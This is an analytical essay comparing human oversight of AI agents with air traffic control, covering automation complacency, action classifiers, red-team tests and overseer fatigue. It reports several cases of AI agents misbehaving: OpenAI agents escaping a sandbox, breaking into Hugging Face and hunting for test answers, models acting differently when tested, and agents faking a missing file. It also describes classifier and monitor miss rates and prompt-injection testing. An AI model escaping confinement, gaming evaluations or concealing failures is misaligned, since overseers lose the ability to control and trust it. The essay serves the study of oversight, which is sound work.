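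A public report also lets other experts re-examine the evidence. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, rebuilt the timeline in more detail from the points of view of the controller and both crews.

AI incidents have no established equivalent. California's law on advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face may not qualify. The law also doesn't create an independent body to investigate incidents.

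OpenAI and Hugging Face have each published an account of the July break-in, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, have published an outside analysis. Readers can partly check the two companies' accounts against each other. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's account described the agent as mapping out what it could do rather than trying to cause damage, which agrees with OpenAI's explanation of the motive.

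The main advantage of this arrangement is speed. OpenAI published its 37-page report 36 days after disclosing the incident. The BFU took almost two years to finish its own, although it issued its first recommendation after three months. AI models change so fast that a report that took two years might describe systems no longer in use.

The drawback is that the company under examination sets the limits. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates include the break-in and suit a study of how the agents worked together, but they leave out the events that matter most for studying human oversight: the warnings in May, the advice of 27 June not to stop the run, the repairs of 5 July and the alert that finally exposed the agents. OpenAI says it is reviewing its responses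 to such incidents separately.

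## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A finding from air traffic control applies to people overseeing AI agents only if its cause is also present there. In NASA's trials, controllers had as little as 90 seconds to resolve a sudden conflict, because aircraft keep moving. A developer whose agent is waiting for an answer has no such deadline, so the controllers' slow responses are a poor guide to how well developers will respond. But controllers also overlooked problems because they had stopped looking for them, and that can happen to anyone who monitors a reliable system.

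### Lessons that carry over

People find it hard to keep watching a process that seldom goes wrong. Researchers have seen people miss signals on clock faces, engine gauges and radar screens, so the cause seems to be human attention rather than the equipment. The testers in Anthropic's experiment also refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many ordinary ones.

AI agents complicate the comparison because they make ordinary mistakes often and dangerous ones rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. The five most common reasons account for 68% of the interruptions, and none of them is about preventing harm, although some of the corrections may have prevented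 it. Users therefore get plenty of practice at noticing when an agent is unhelpful, and may think they are supervising it carefully even if they have never caught a dangerous command.

Skill fades without practice too, although the evidence here is weaker. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills it requires. Much of their evidence comes from related tasks. One study they cite found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which differs considerably from reviewing code. Gaube and colleagues cite an observational study on the risk of skill loss among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. This is a closer match because the doctors were experts doing their normal work.

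Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never done the job by hand applies sooner to coding agents, because a beginner can use one from the first day. Mitchell and colleagues point out that experts have the same problem when they use an agent to write in a programming language they don't know.

Software also hands back the cases it cannot handle to a person who has been doing something else. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and that on the most complex tasks it asks more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic reasonably counts these stops as a kind of oversight. In 35% of them, the agent offers a choice between approaches, which gives a developer more to work with than a controller has when two aircraft turn red on the display.

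But the developer may not be ready to answer the agent's question. Claude Code's typical stretch of work between messages lasts about 45 seconds, and few people lose track of the work in that time. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A developer who returns after one of those has to answer a question about work they did not follow. The agent also asks only when something prompts it to, so this kind of stop doesn't catch mistakes it makes without any sign of doubt.

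In both jobs, people can have formal authority without understanding what the system is doing, but for different reasons. NASA's controllers lacked information because their screens could not show a conflict that the software had missed. A developer usually has a log of nearly everything the agent did but has trouble using it. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents producing a mixture of written reasoning, tool calls, plans and messages between components faster than anyone can read it. They add that the written reasoning may not reflect what drove the agent's actions, so even someone who reads every line can be wrong about why the agent changed its plan.

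### The main differences

Air traffic controllers and people who oversee advanced AI have the same limits, but their work and software differ in ways that affect how far the controllers' results apply to AI oversight.

| Property | Air traffic control | AI agents | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One sector and a short list of instructions | Almost anything done on a computer | Training and alerts cover fewer of the possible failures |
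| Error | Less than the minimum distance | Harm that may have no agreed measure | Failure rates are harder to state |
| Software under observation | Same calculation, watched or not | May behave differently in a test | A good record is weaker evidence |
| Span | One sector per controller or pair | Any number of agents per person | Nothing limits the workload |
| Training | Licensed staff | Anyone with an account | Controllers' results are probably optimistic |
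| Stopping | Aircraft keep flying | An agent can wait | Slow reactions cost less |
| Undoing | A collision is final | People can reverse most actions | Checking afterwards is worth more |

### Bounded and open tasks

Controllers mostly solve problems by changing an aircraft's heading, height or speed. The syllabus that Carvell and colleagues took from the basic course for British controllers covers three kinds of conflict: one aircraft catching up with another, two crossing, and two meeting head-on. A college can train every student in all three. A designer can write one alert that covers them all, because each involves two aircraft getting too close.

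Nobody could write such a syllabus for AI agents. Anthropic sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through the programming interface other companies use to build on its models. Nearly half were software engineering. The rest included showing patients' medical records, moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory and trading cryptocurrency, though Anthropic could not tell which of these were simulated. No single person could recognise a mistake in all of them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before release has the same problem, because companies sell agents on their flexibility and a tester cannot list everything an agent might do.

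Real air traffic control is less bounded than this contrast implies. Carvell and colleagues argue that academic researchers have simplified the job until their software could do it, and that this partly explains why automated decisions still seem distant after five decades of work. Carvell and colleagues simplified it too, though less. Their AI agents controlled a fictional sector, did not have to speak to pilots, and followed agreements with neighbouring sectors that the researchers had fixed in advance. A working controller also deals with sick passengers, closed runways and pilots who mishear. The task looks well bounded in most trials partly because researchers made it so, and supervision in a real sector would probably be harder than it appears in the trials.

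An agent's task can also be much narrower than managing a sector. A company might let an agent read customers' emails and sort them into five folders, with no other tools. The worst it can do is misfile an email, and a supervisor could learn its habits in an afternoon. How open the task is depends on the model and on the permissions, which the company sets. Narrow permissions make an agent less useful, since flexibility is much of the reason for buying one. The lessons from controllers therefore fit some agents much better than others, and fit worst where a company has given a general agent access to everything.

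### Can anyone check the result?

A common argument against the comparison, that air traffic control has a clear measure of success and AI agents' work has none, is only partly right on both points.

A computer can count losses of separation, when aircraft come closer than the minimum distance, from radar data without an expert, and two computers will get nearly the same count. But the instructors at NATS, who train and assess controllers, do not accept that a controller who keeps the minimum distance has controlled safely. Trainees learn to give instructions that stay safe without a follow-up, even if the wind changes or the pilot responds slowly. Carvell and colleagues put two AI agents through the training college's exercises, adapted for machines. Instructors saw no loss of separation from either agent but graded both unsatisfactory on safety. In one assessment, they counted one unsafe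 instruction and six occasions on which the agent had failed to ensure separation.

Six such lapses can easily have no effect on the distance count. If one lapse in 100 ended in a loss of separation (an invented figure), a controller who committed six would still finish with a clean record 94% of the time. The losses would appear over thousands of hours, so the count works well for judging a whole system over a year but poorly for judging one controller, or one new program, over an afternoon.

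Judging the method takes experts, and they do not fully agree. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors score each of 19 half-hour runs, some by trainees and some by AI agents. The average correlation between the instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That is far better than chance but well short of the consistency of radar. The instructors agreed with each other about the AI agents as much as they did about the trainees.

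Contrary to the other half of the argument, people can verify agents' work in a good deal of programming. Developers write automated tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A computer can run thousands of tests in minutes without becoming less reliable as it goes. For some programs, developers can also produce a formal proof, which shows mathematically that the code meets a written specification for every possible input. A small checking program verifies each step, so nobody has to trust the person or agent who wrote the proof. Air traffic control has no equivalent guarantee, because nobody can predict the wind with certainty.

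Proofs and tests check only what someone thought to specify. If the specification for a program that sorts payments requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that discards every payment and returns an empty list satisfies it, and the proof will be valid. The developer has to add that the output must contain the same payments as the input. Even then, the proof can't show whether the customer wanted them sorted by date. Tests have the same weakness and cover only some inputs. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed that code was correct once it had passed its tests.

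Much of what agents produce has no specification to check it against. Nobody can prove that a summary of a market is fair. The biologists who tested agents on fruit fly videos found that an answer in the accepted range came from a faulty method. Harm may also fall outside the task that the tests cover. An agent can write perfect code that passes every test and, while doing so, copy the customer list to a public server.

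In both jobs, then, a simple measure covers part of the work and experts have to judge the rest. Distance between aircraft is closely tied to the risk of collision and is known within minutes. A test result reflects only what the developer specified, and damage elsewhere may stay hidden for months. Agents' tasks also vary far more than controllers' do. A mathematical proof written in a form a computer can check is easier to verify than an hour of air traffic control, while advice on whether to buy a company may take years to prove right or wrong.

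### Software that may adapt to its supervisor

NASA's conflict-solving program worked the same way whether or not a controller was watching. Controllers could learn how it behaved, including its trouble with climbing aircraft, and rely on that knowledge. AI developers reported in 2025 and 2026 that some of their models can recognise a test and then behave differently. A long clean record under close review is weaker evidence about an AI agent than about a conflict solver, because the agent may not behave as well once the review stops.

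The supervisor may also change the software, because their responses can be used to train it. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a human in the loop to three sources. In aviation the person prevents harm, in autonomous weapons the person authorises serious actions, and in machine learning the person's responses help to train the model. Someone who uses an AI agent may be doing all three at once. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work and trains the next model on them, a tired user's quick click counts the same as a careful reader's consent. Over time, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make users read even less.

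In the controller trials, accepting a route did not teach the software to propose more agreeable ones. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility that approvals could have this effect on AI agents, but do not report measuring it in any agent on the market. A company would largely avoid the problem if it judged its models on whether their work was correct and ignored approvals.

In some experiments, agents have concealed failures, for example by making up a file they could not find. An agent can do this without any understanding of its supervisor, since training on finished tasks may make it likely to produce something that looks like a finished task. Either way, the supervisor is misled, much as the Brazilian controllers were when their screens showed a planned altitude as if someone had ordered it. A supervisor can ask for missing information but has no reason to question false information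 that looks normal.

### Who supervises, and how much

One or two controllers handle each sector of airspace, and managers split the sector or hold traffic back when it gets too busy. Nobody sets a comparable limit on how many AI agents one person oversees. If a developer runs ten agents and each needs a decision every twenty minutes, the developer has to make one every two minutes on average. That pace is harder than it sounds because each decision concerns a different piece of work, whereas a controller's next problem usually involves aircraft already on the screen, in airspace the controller has memorized.

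Agents are easier to oversee than aircraft in one respect. A controller's task gets harder faster than traffic grows, but agents on unrelated projects can't get in each other's way, so the work of overseeing them grows only in proportion to their number. This advantage disappears if the agents share files or can message each other, as OpenAI's did in the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may not be feasible at all for systems of many interacting agents.

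People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic found that humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions its customers' agents took on the simplest tasks and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is understandable, because reviewing each step of a long task takes more time than most people have, but a safety planner would want more supervision on the harder tasks.

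Controllers are also selected and trained. The British basic course takes five months, includes about 30 simulator exercises, and is only the first stage towards a licence. By contrast, anyone with an account can supervise a coding agent. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people to learn whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex technical work. It reported that average use of the tool was 20 hours a week, so many people spend half of their working time supervising an agent.

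Experience may partly replace training. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with every action automatically approved. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

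That may be right, in which case they resemble the active controllers in NASA's 2012 trial. But the averages could also hide two groups, one that interrupts often and one that approves everything and looks away. People who last for 750 sessions are also the ones who like the tool. Most importantly, the interruption figures do not show whether users step in when something dangerous is happening. Controllers must demonstrate something close to that skill to hold a licence, but users of AI agents never have to.

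Users know what they wanted, which gives them one advantage over a hired supervisor. But they also benefit when the agent finishes quickly. Mitchell and colleagues see this double role as a problem, and controllers mostly avoid it.

### Pausing, confining, replaying and undoing

An airliner at 450 knots travels seven and a half nautical miles while a controller thinks for a minute. It cannot stop, so a controller who wants more time has to turn an aircraft or make it circle, which adds to the traffic somewhere else. A person can pause an AI agent for an hour or a week, and this usually only causes delay. Much of the danger in NASA's trials came from conflicts that the software found late, whereas a paused agent does not become more dangerous while someone reads the log. The exception is an agent stopped halfway through a change to a live system, such as one that has left a website split between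 two databases.

People can also confine an agent to a sandbox before it starts, with a copy of the data and no internet access, and let it make its mistakes there. Controllers can practise on simulated traffic, but the software eventually has to control real aircraft with passengers on board. An agent can do much of its useful work inside the sandbox, and a person need only check the output. This works only if the sandbox is secure, though, and OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in a server that was part of theirs.

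An AI agent's mistake is also easier to replay than an air traffic controller's. Investigators of a midair collision have recordings and can simulate the encounter, but they cannot put the same controller through the same night again. A developer can restore the files to their earlier state, give an agent the same task and see whether it repeats the mistake. Since models do not always produce the same output, the developer needs many replays, perhaps a hundred, to estimate how often the mistake occurs.

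The last advantage is that people can often undo what an agent has done. Programmers keep a history of their code and can return to any earlier version. In the sample of nearly a million actions, Anthropic judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It also found that 80% of all the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

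The 0.8% is less comforting for a long task than for a single action. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 200 actions would have an 80% chance of taking at least one. But the 0.8% is an average, and the actions are surely not spread evenly. An agent that answers customers takes one with every reply, while an agent that fixes code on a developer's laptop may never take one.

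Anthropic also judged each action by itself, because it could not link the actions of its customers' agents into sequences. If an agent deletes one of two copies of a file, the deletion is reversible. Deleting the second copy is not, but a reviewer will notice this only if they remember the first deletion. Anthropic used its own model to make these judgements, could check them only in part, and covered only agents built on its models. Some irreversible harm also doesn't look irreversible at the time. For example, a company can't make a stranger forget a password that an agent has revealed.

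Subject to those limits, the advantages are large. They mostly give people longer to notice a problem, and people are better at noticing eventually than quickly. But someone still has to recognise the problem, as OpenAI's response to the June alert showed.

### The argument over aviation as a model

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply the older research most directly, treating Bainbridge's irony as a description of AI agents today. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They argue that better displays won't solve the problem because displays help only people who still have the skill and attention to use them. They also doubt that better-behaved models will make supervision unnecessary, partly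 because the human feedback that shapes those models comes from the same tired people who supervise them.

The Communications of the ACM article adds examples from other kinds of transport. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, the pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet out of control. Drivers who use adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, take longer to respond to hazards. The best argument for applying the aviation lessons to AI is that similar problems have appeared in control rooms, cockpits and cars, among people with very different training. It would be surprising if people who supervise AI agents escaped them.

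A second group of writers wants to borrow aviation's institutions. In Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, an air safety researcher compares today's AI industry with aviation's early and much more dangerous years, when pilots crashed because they forgot to lower the landing gear, until the industry fitted a warning. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) draw on liability rules for aviation software and other fields to propose how AI developers should document safety. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds aviation most useful as a guide to incident reporting, because airlines, regulators and investigators are separate bodies. It argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

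Supporters of that borrowing concede some of its limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes the airline safety record to many overlapping safeguards and to an industry whose interests line up well with public safety, since passengers avoid airlines that crash. It notes that other forms of aviation have much weaker records, and that after a series of failures the United States passed a law in 2020 to limit how far manufacturers certify their own safety-critical systems. The record therefore depends on a particular arrangement that took decades to build and still needed repair. If an AI company's agent harms someone who isn't a customer, the company's customers may never find out, and so would have no reason to leave.

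*Against most AI risk analogies* objects to arguing about AI risk by analogy. It contends that people choose comparisons for the picture they evoke. Someone who compares AI to a baby chimpanzee that may grow up to attack its owner could have chosen a golden retriever, and nothing about AI settles which comparison is right. An analogy can show that an outcome is possible, but the essay denies that it can show the outcome is likely, and it asks for detailed arguments about the systems themselves.

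The essay does not discuss aviation, but the charge of choosing examples selectively applies here too. A writer who wanted to reassure people about automation could pick passenger lifts, which used to have human operators and now run without them. Few people think an attendant would make lifts safer. Air traffic control supports the warning partly because it is harder to automate, and its software still makes mistakes that people can catch.

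Gaube and colleagues object on more specific grounds. They build on the older research and tried their own framework on air traffic control, but they think AI oversight raises problems that research doesn't cover. An AI system's reliability can drift after release. Some faults show up only across many cases, so nobody could find them by checking a single output. And companies release new versions so quickly that supervisors have little time to learn how each one fails.

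The most serious objection to the comparison is that the hazards in aviation, such as storms, worn parts, bad forecasts and tired people, do not look for gaps in safeguards. An AI agent pursuing a goal may try one route after another until it finds one that nobody blocked, and the effect is the same whether or not anything like hostility is behind it. OpenAI's agents did this when they went looking for the answers to their test. For such systems, a bank's precautions against its own staff may be a better model than an airline's precautions, because a bank assumes that some employees will learn what the auditors check.

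This objection is strong against estimating an agent's failure rate the way engineers estimate an engine's. It is much weaker against the research on controllers, which is evidence about people. A person who has approved 60 harmless requests will read the next one less carefully, whether or not an AI model resembles a conflict solver. If anything, the objection makes the controllers' results more worrying. Controllers with years of training missed or were late to notice failures that the software did nothing to hide, in a task with three basic shapes of conflict and an agreed definition of error. An untrained user with an open-ended task has no obvious reason to do better, and would do worse if the agent's reports were misleading.

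Such a user can instead limit the agent before it starts, stop it at any point and undo most of its changes. The essay's requirement for detailed arguments suits this part of the comparison well, because these advantages depend on facts about each system that someone can look up, such as which files the agent can reach, whether a backup exists, and who receives an email before anyone has reviewed it.

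## Ways to improve oversight and the evidence for each

Limiting what an AI agent can access leaves its supervisor with fewer problems to catch. Air traffic researchers have tried something similar by giving software complete control of some aircraft and leaving the rest to the human controller.

### Delegating whole flights and whole tasks

In NASA's trials, the controller and the software could both send instructions to the same aircraft, and sometimes they worked against each other. Putting only one of them in charge of each aircraft prevents this. It also keeps the controller in practice, because part of the traffic still needs separating by hand. ARGOS, the Maastricht prototype, would start this way with simple flights.

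The Maastricht plan also includes a check that instructions take effect. Hendrickx describes software that sends an aircraft a new altitude and then reads the altitude the crew has selected, which the aircraft transmits automatically. In the Gol accident, the controllers' screens showed an altitude that nobody had sent to the crew.

When a controller and software share a sector, they can face a mixed conflict, in which the controller handles one aircraft and the software handles the other. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to resolve it. The controller can solve the conflict, or hand their aircraft to the software and let it do so. The software can propose a solution and wait for the controller to approve or veto it. Or the software can steer its own aircraft around the controller's, which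 saves the controller work but may produce a worse route because only one aircraft can move.

Mixed conflicts are surprisingly common. If a sector holds 20 aircraft and the software controls ten, there are 190 pairs of aircraft. The software controls both aircraft in 45 pairs, the controller controls both in another 45, and the remaining 100 are mixed. Delegating half the flights therefore relieves the controller of less than a quarter of the pairs, unless the delegated flights stay clear of all the others.

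The 2022 paper also reports that controllers seemed to drop delegated flights from their mental picture, so a mixed conflict could surprise them. It suggests that the software flag such conflicts early, as the planning controller at Maastricht already does for the executive controller. The controller is still responsible for every flight in the sector in this concept, including the delegated ones, so delegation reduces the monitoring problem but doesn't remove it.

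In *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024), six Maastricht controllers could delegate any flight to software or take it back at any time during 90-minute simulator runs. The software handled 70% of the flights that entered and left the sector at the same height for 95% of their time there, compared with 50% of the flights that had to change height. All six controllers wanted to handle complex climbs and descents themselves. Their caution was probably sensible, because NASA's software had most trouble with climbing and descending aircraft.

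Later work at Delft, reported in de Rooij's dissertation *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), looked for a rule to decide which flights to delegate. In one experiment, controllers saw snapshots of real traffic with one flight added and rated how complex that flight was. They agreed on the simplest and hardest flights but differed on those in between, which suggests that a centre could use one rule for all its controllers. The ratings depended mostly on how the flight might interact with others. In the last and most realistic experiment, controllers preferred a rule based on such interactions to one based on traffic streams, and the interaction rule was slightly more efficient. De Rooij also concluded that there would be fewer mixed conflicts if the software could give the same instructions as controllers and knew the same agreements with neighbouring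 sectors.

This is good evidence that controllers will accept the arrangement, but weak evidence that it is safe. The 2024 study measured which flights controllers delegated, what instructions they gave, how busy they felt and what they thought, but not whether they noticed a delegated flight going wrong. The simulation had no wind, and instructions reached the aircraft without delay.

This may also reduce workload only slightly. In the 1990s, researchers proposed putting problem-free flights in a separate group, but de Rooij and colleagues note that this gave limited relief because controllers already pay those flights little attention. If a centre then fills the freed capacity with more traffic, each controller ends up with a sector full of hard cases. Trainees also lose the easy flights they would have learned on. Hendrickx expects the time saved to allow more simulator training, which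 could make up for some of that lost practice.

Pham, Ali and colleagues argue in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems* that the roles of person and software should shift with the situation, for example when an aircraft loses its radio, rather than stay fixed. They are right that a simple flight can become difficult, but their proposal is conceptual, and shifting authority in the middle of an emergency is what went wrong in some of NASA's trials. The Delft arrangement already lets a controller take back a whole flight, which at least makes it clear who is controlling it.

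A software team can delegate in the same way by giving an agent a whole low-risk task, such as updating a manual in a separate copy of the files, and keeping work on the payment system for its own staff. The equivalent of a mixed conflict is the agent changing shared code that a developer's work depends on. Some companies already delegate whole tasks. Anthropic reports that the vehicle company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews the finished changes in the morning. This shows that the arrangement is practical, but Anthropic gives no error counts, so we can learn little from the example about how well the morning review works.

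Delegation could also change who is liable for mistakes. According to Hendrickx, the legal study for ARGOS predicted that liability would shift from operators to organisations and producers, and that its basis would shift from negligence to product defects. Controllers would then be less likely to be blamed for a flight they had not been following.

### Examining the software as a trainee

People need to know how well software does a job before they delegate the job to it. Carvell and colleagues at NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute adopted the British training college's method of testing people for testing software agents. An agent can practise any number of times on about 30 exercises, but the examination exercises are withheld until the test.

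The examination has three half-hour runs. An instructor watches each one and writes a report that grades safety, controlling, planning and coordination on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved". A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each skill is satisfactory. There is no pass mark, but a candidate has to be satisfactory in every skill. The assessor forgives a small isolated error but not a pattern of errors.

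The team examined two agents in January 2025. Falcon, which searches for the most efficient set of routes, was satisfactory only in coordination. Hawk, which follows rules taken from interviews with experts, was not satisfactory in any area. The reports were specific enough to act on. According to one, Hawk made short-term plans without always considering the bigger picture, so its developers made it look for conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. When Hawk was examined again in August, it was satisfactory in every area except safety.

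The instructors' grades agreed well enough to be useful. Carvell and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.59 between instructors and a Kendall's W of 0.64, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The W adds little to the correlation as evidence, because with seven raters a W of 0.64 implies an average rank correlation of about 0.58. A better test was to shuffle each instructor's grades at random many times. The shuffled grades agreed far less than the real ones, so chance is very unlikely to explain the agreement.

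A correlation of 0.59 means that any one instructor's grade is still very noisy. If the instructors' errors are independent, the average of three instructors' grades would correlate at about 0.81 with the average of three others'. A regulator could therefore make the examination much more reliable by having three people grade each run and averaging their grades.

The 90-minute examination is too short to measure how often software fails, so it cannot replace counting failures over a long period. Even if an agent never loses separation during the examination, its true rate could be as high as two losses an hour, at the usual 95% confidence level.

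Part of Hawk's improvement may also come from familiarity with the test. The paper describes only three examination exercises, so Hawk probably took the same ones twice, and between attempts its developers read detailed reports on its performance. The team plans to add automatically generated exercises, which would allow a new test each time.

A company could examine coding agents similarly, with hidden tasks and experienced engineers who grade the method as well as the result. The biologists' fruit fly task shows why the method matters. The company could also mix people's work with agents' work, as the NATS team did, to find out whether its graders are equally consistent on both.

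AI agents could recognise the examination and behave differently in it, which Hawk and Falcon cannot do. The hidden exercises would have to look like ordinary work, which is harder to arrange for an agent that can search its surroundings for clues. Each new version of a model also needs a new examination. This takes 90 minutes of simulation plus the graders' time, which is little compared with a controller's five-month basic course.

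### A second model as the checker

An examination happens before the agent starts work, while an action classifier checks each step as the agent takes it. The classifier caught many more dangerous commands than paid testers did, which makes it the remedy with the clearest experimental support. To test whether the classifier could be improved, Anthropic worked for two weeks with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Some attacks sent data to outsiders and others caused more general damage.

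Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that the classifier had missed. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a folder contains unsaved work. When Apollo tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

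If the unseen set contained 1,000 attacks and the classifier originally missed 120, the changes would catch 60 of those but let through about 18 that it had previously caught. The total would be 78 misses, or 7.8%, which is close to the reported 7%, a figure that also includes the attacks Anthropic had studied. Fixing some failures can therefore cause a smaller number of new ones, which a company will miss if it retests only the old failures.

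Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in real use, because Apollo designed the attacks to get through, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. The classifier did better with more context about the surroundings, which supports the suspicion that the testers failed partly because they saw only the text of the command.

Another test in the same post is weaker evidence for the classifier than it first appears. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, tested prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions meant to divert the agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. But with no safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, or about two attempts in 2,160, so the result is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

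The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence about checkers. Without safeguards, 19.03% of the attacks on it succeeded. With OpenAI's own automatic reviewer, 5.83% did (42 of 720), so the reviewer stopped about seven in ten of the attacks that would have worked. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, paid for the test and notes that OpenAI has since released a newer version of the reviewer.

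Someone still has to supervise the checker. Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different information, as two of Maastricht's conflict alerts do. The near-term alert warns up to six minutes ahead and follows the route that the controller has cleared. The short-term alert warns two minutes ahead and uses only radar positions, according to the 2022 Delft paper. If the recorded route is wrong, the near-term alert may not trigger, but the short-term alert will still respond to where the aircraft are heading. An AI checker that comes from the same company as the agent and reads the same text is less independent. Blocking the agent's internet connection would be a more independent safeguard, because the block works whatever either model concludes.

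A reviewer who read a random sample of the actions that the classifier allowed would find very few mistakes. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous (an invented figure) and the classifier misses 7% of those, the reviewer would have to read about 140,000 allowed commands to find one mistake. Planting dangerous commands is much more efficient, because with 200 of them a company could measure a 7% miss rate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

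Planted attacks test only the dangers that somebody has thought of, though, and an attacker may think of others. Gaube and colleagues point out that oversight systems can also become targets. Apollo's work is useful here because the attacks came from people outside the company that built the classifier. A team that writes attacks on its own classifier is likely to overlook the same dangers it missed when building it.

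### Protecting the overseer

People will still have to judge some actions, such as those a classifier wrongly blocks and changes to a system that customers use. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research from several fields and propose ways to keep these people alert and skilled. They report no trial of their own.

| Proposal | What would change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The overseer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Early evidence from other AI tools suggests that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance |
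| Review in batches | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all the changes together | Indirect: users reject whole plans far more often than single commands |
| Planted errors | The employer adds known mistakes and counts how many the overseer catches | Anthropic's tester study shows that this can measure attention, but not that it improves it |
| Breaks, rotation and shifts | People swap tasks before they tire | Strong for watching in general, none reported for agents |
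| Work without AI | Overseers regularly do the task by hand | Older control experiments support it, none reported for agents |
| Tracking questions | The employer checks whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise | New and untested |
| Tracking style | The employer checks whether the agent's output gets more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | New and untested |

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish measures that rely on the overseer's judgement at the time from those that don't. A prompt such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" works only if the overseer thinks about it, and after 50 prompts many people will type the first answer that comes to mind. Breaks, rotation, planted errors and audits still work when the overseer is tired. Given how badly the testers did even when fresh, an employer should probably start with these four measures.

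Aviation has stricter versions of several of these ideas, besides its limits on traffic in each sector. US federal rules stop tower controllers from working more than ten hours in a row. European licensing rules require each centre to set a limit, of at most 90 days, on how long controllers can go without working their sectors before their authorisation lapses. In both cases, someone other than the controller applies the rule. No such rule applies to a developer who has run agents for 14 hours or has not written code for months.

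These limits do not prove that the proposals will work. Aviation has not tested them in isolation, because no centre could let half its controllers work unlimited hours for comparison. Breaks can also create risk, as at Überlingen, where one controller's break left the other working alone. A company that gives breaks to people who oversee agents also has to either pause the agents or pay somebody to take over.

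In a more recent example of skill practice, Maastricht used what Hendrickx calls high-intensity training to keep its controllers competent when there was little traffic during the COVID-19 pandemic. His slides don't include evidence of how well it worked, but they suggest that the centre did not expect quiet shifts to maintain skill. A supervisor of very reliable software would have quiet shifts all the time.

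Practice without AI probably reduces output by less than managers fear. Anthropic says teams using the classifier ship about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt it may have been faster anyway. If that gain is real and developers work without any AI one day in five, the week's output is still 20% higher than before. They would lose a fifth of the gain to stay able to judge the other four days' work.

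Monitoring overseers has risks, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. An employer can reuse data on review times for performance ratings. Reviewers who know that quick approvals count against them can leave the prompt open without reading it, so that inattention is recorded as careful review. Tests with planted errors are harder to cheat on, but if reviewers can tell which errors are planted, catching them doesn't show that the reviewers would catch real ones.

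### Separating the overseer from the user

Mitchell and colleagues propose that developers no longer act as both user and overseer, so that whoever oversees an action does not benefit from its approval.

Gaube and colleagues also separate using a system from overseeing it, but they treat these as roles that one person may hold. In their worked example of air traffic control, the controller uses the conflict software and also oversees it in real time, because every decision to accept or reject a suggestion is a check on the software. A supervisor watches several sectors at once, engineers look through logged data for patterns, and compliance staff can suspend a system. The example therefore supports adding overseers who look at different things over different periods, but gives little support to taking the decision away from the user.

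Their framework describes oversight, and nobody has yet shown that filling it in makes a system safer. Applying it on paper still revealed a weakness of adding people. In their hiring example, two people had a formal duty to oversee the software, and the authors saw a risk that each would leave it to the other. For air traffic control, they list unclear responsibility between controllers and supervisors as a way oversight can fail.

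The Hugging Face break-in suggests a further limit to separating reviewers from the people running a test. The OpenAI staff who handled the June alert apparently weren't running the test, so they had less reason to want it to continue, but they still advised that it could. Separation can remove a motive to approve, but it doesn't give reviewers the judgement to recognise danger or the authority to stop it.

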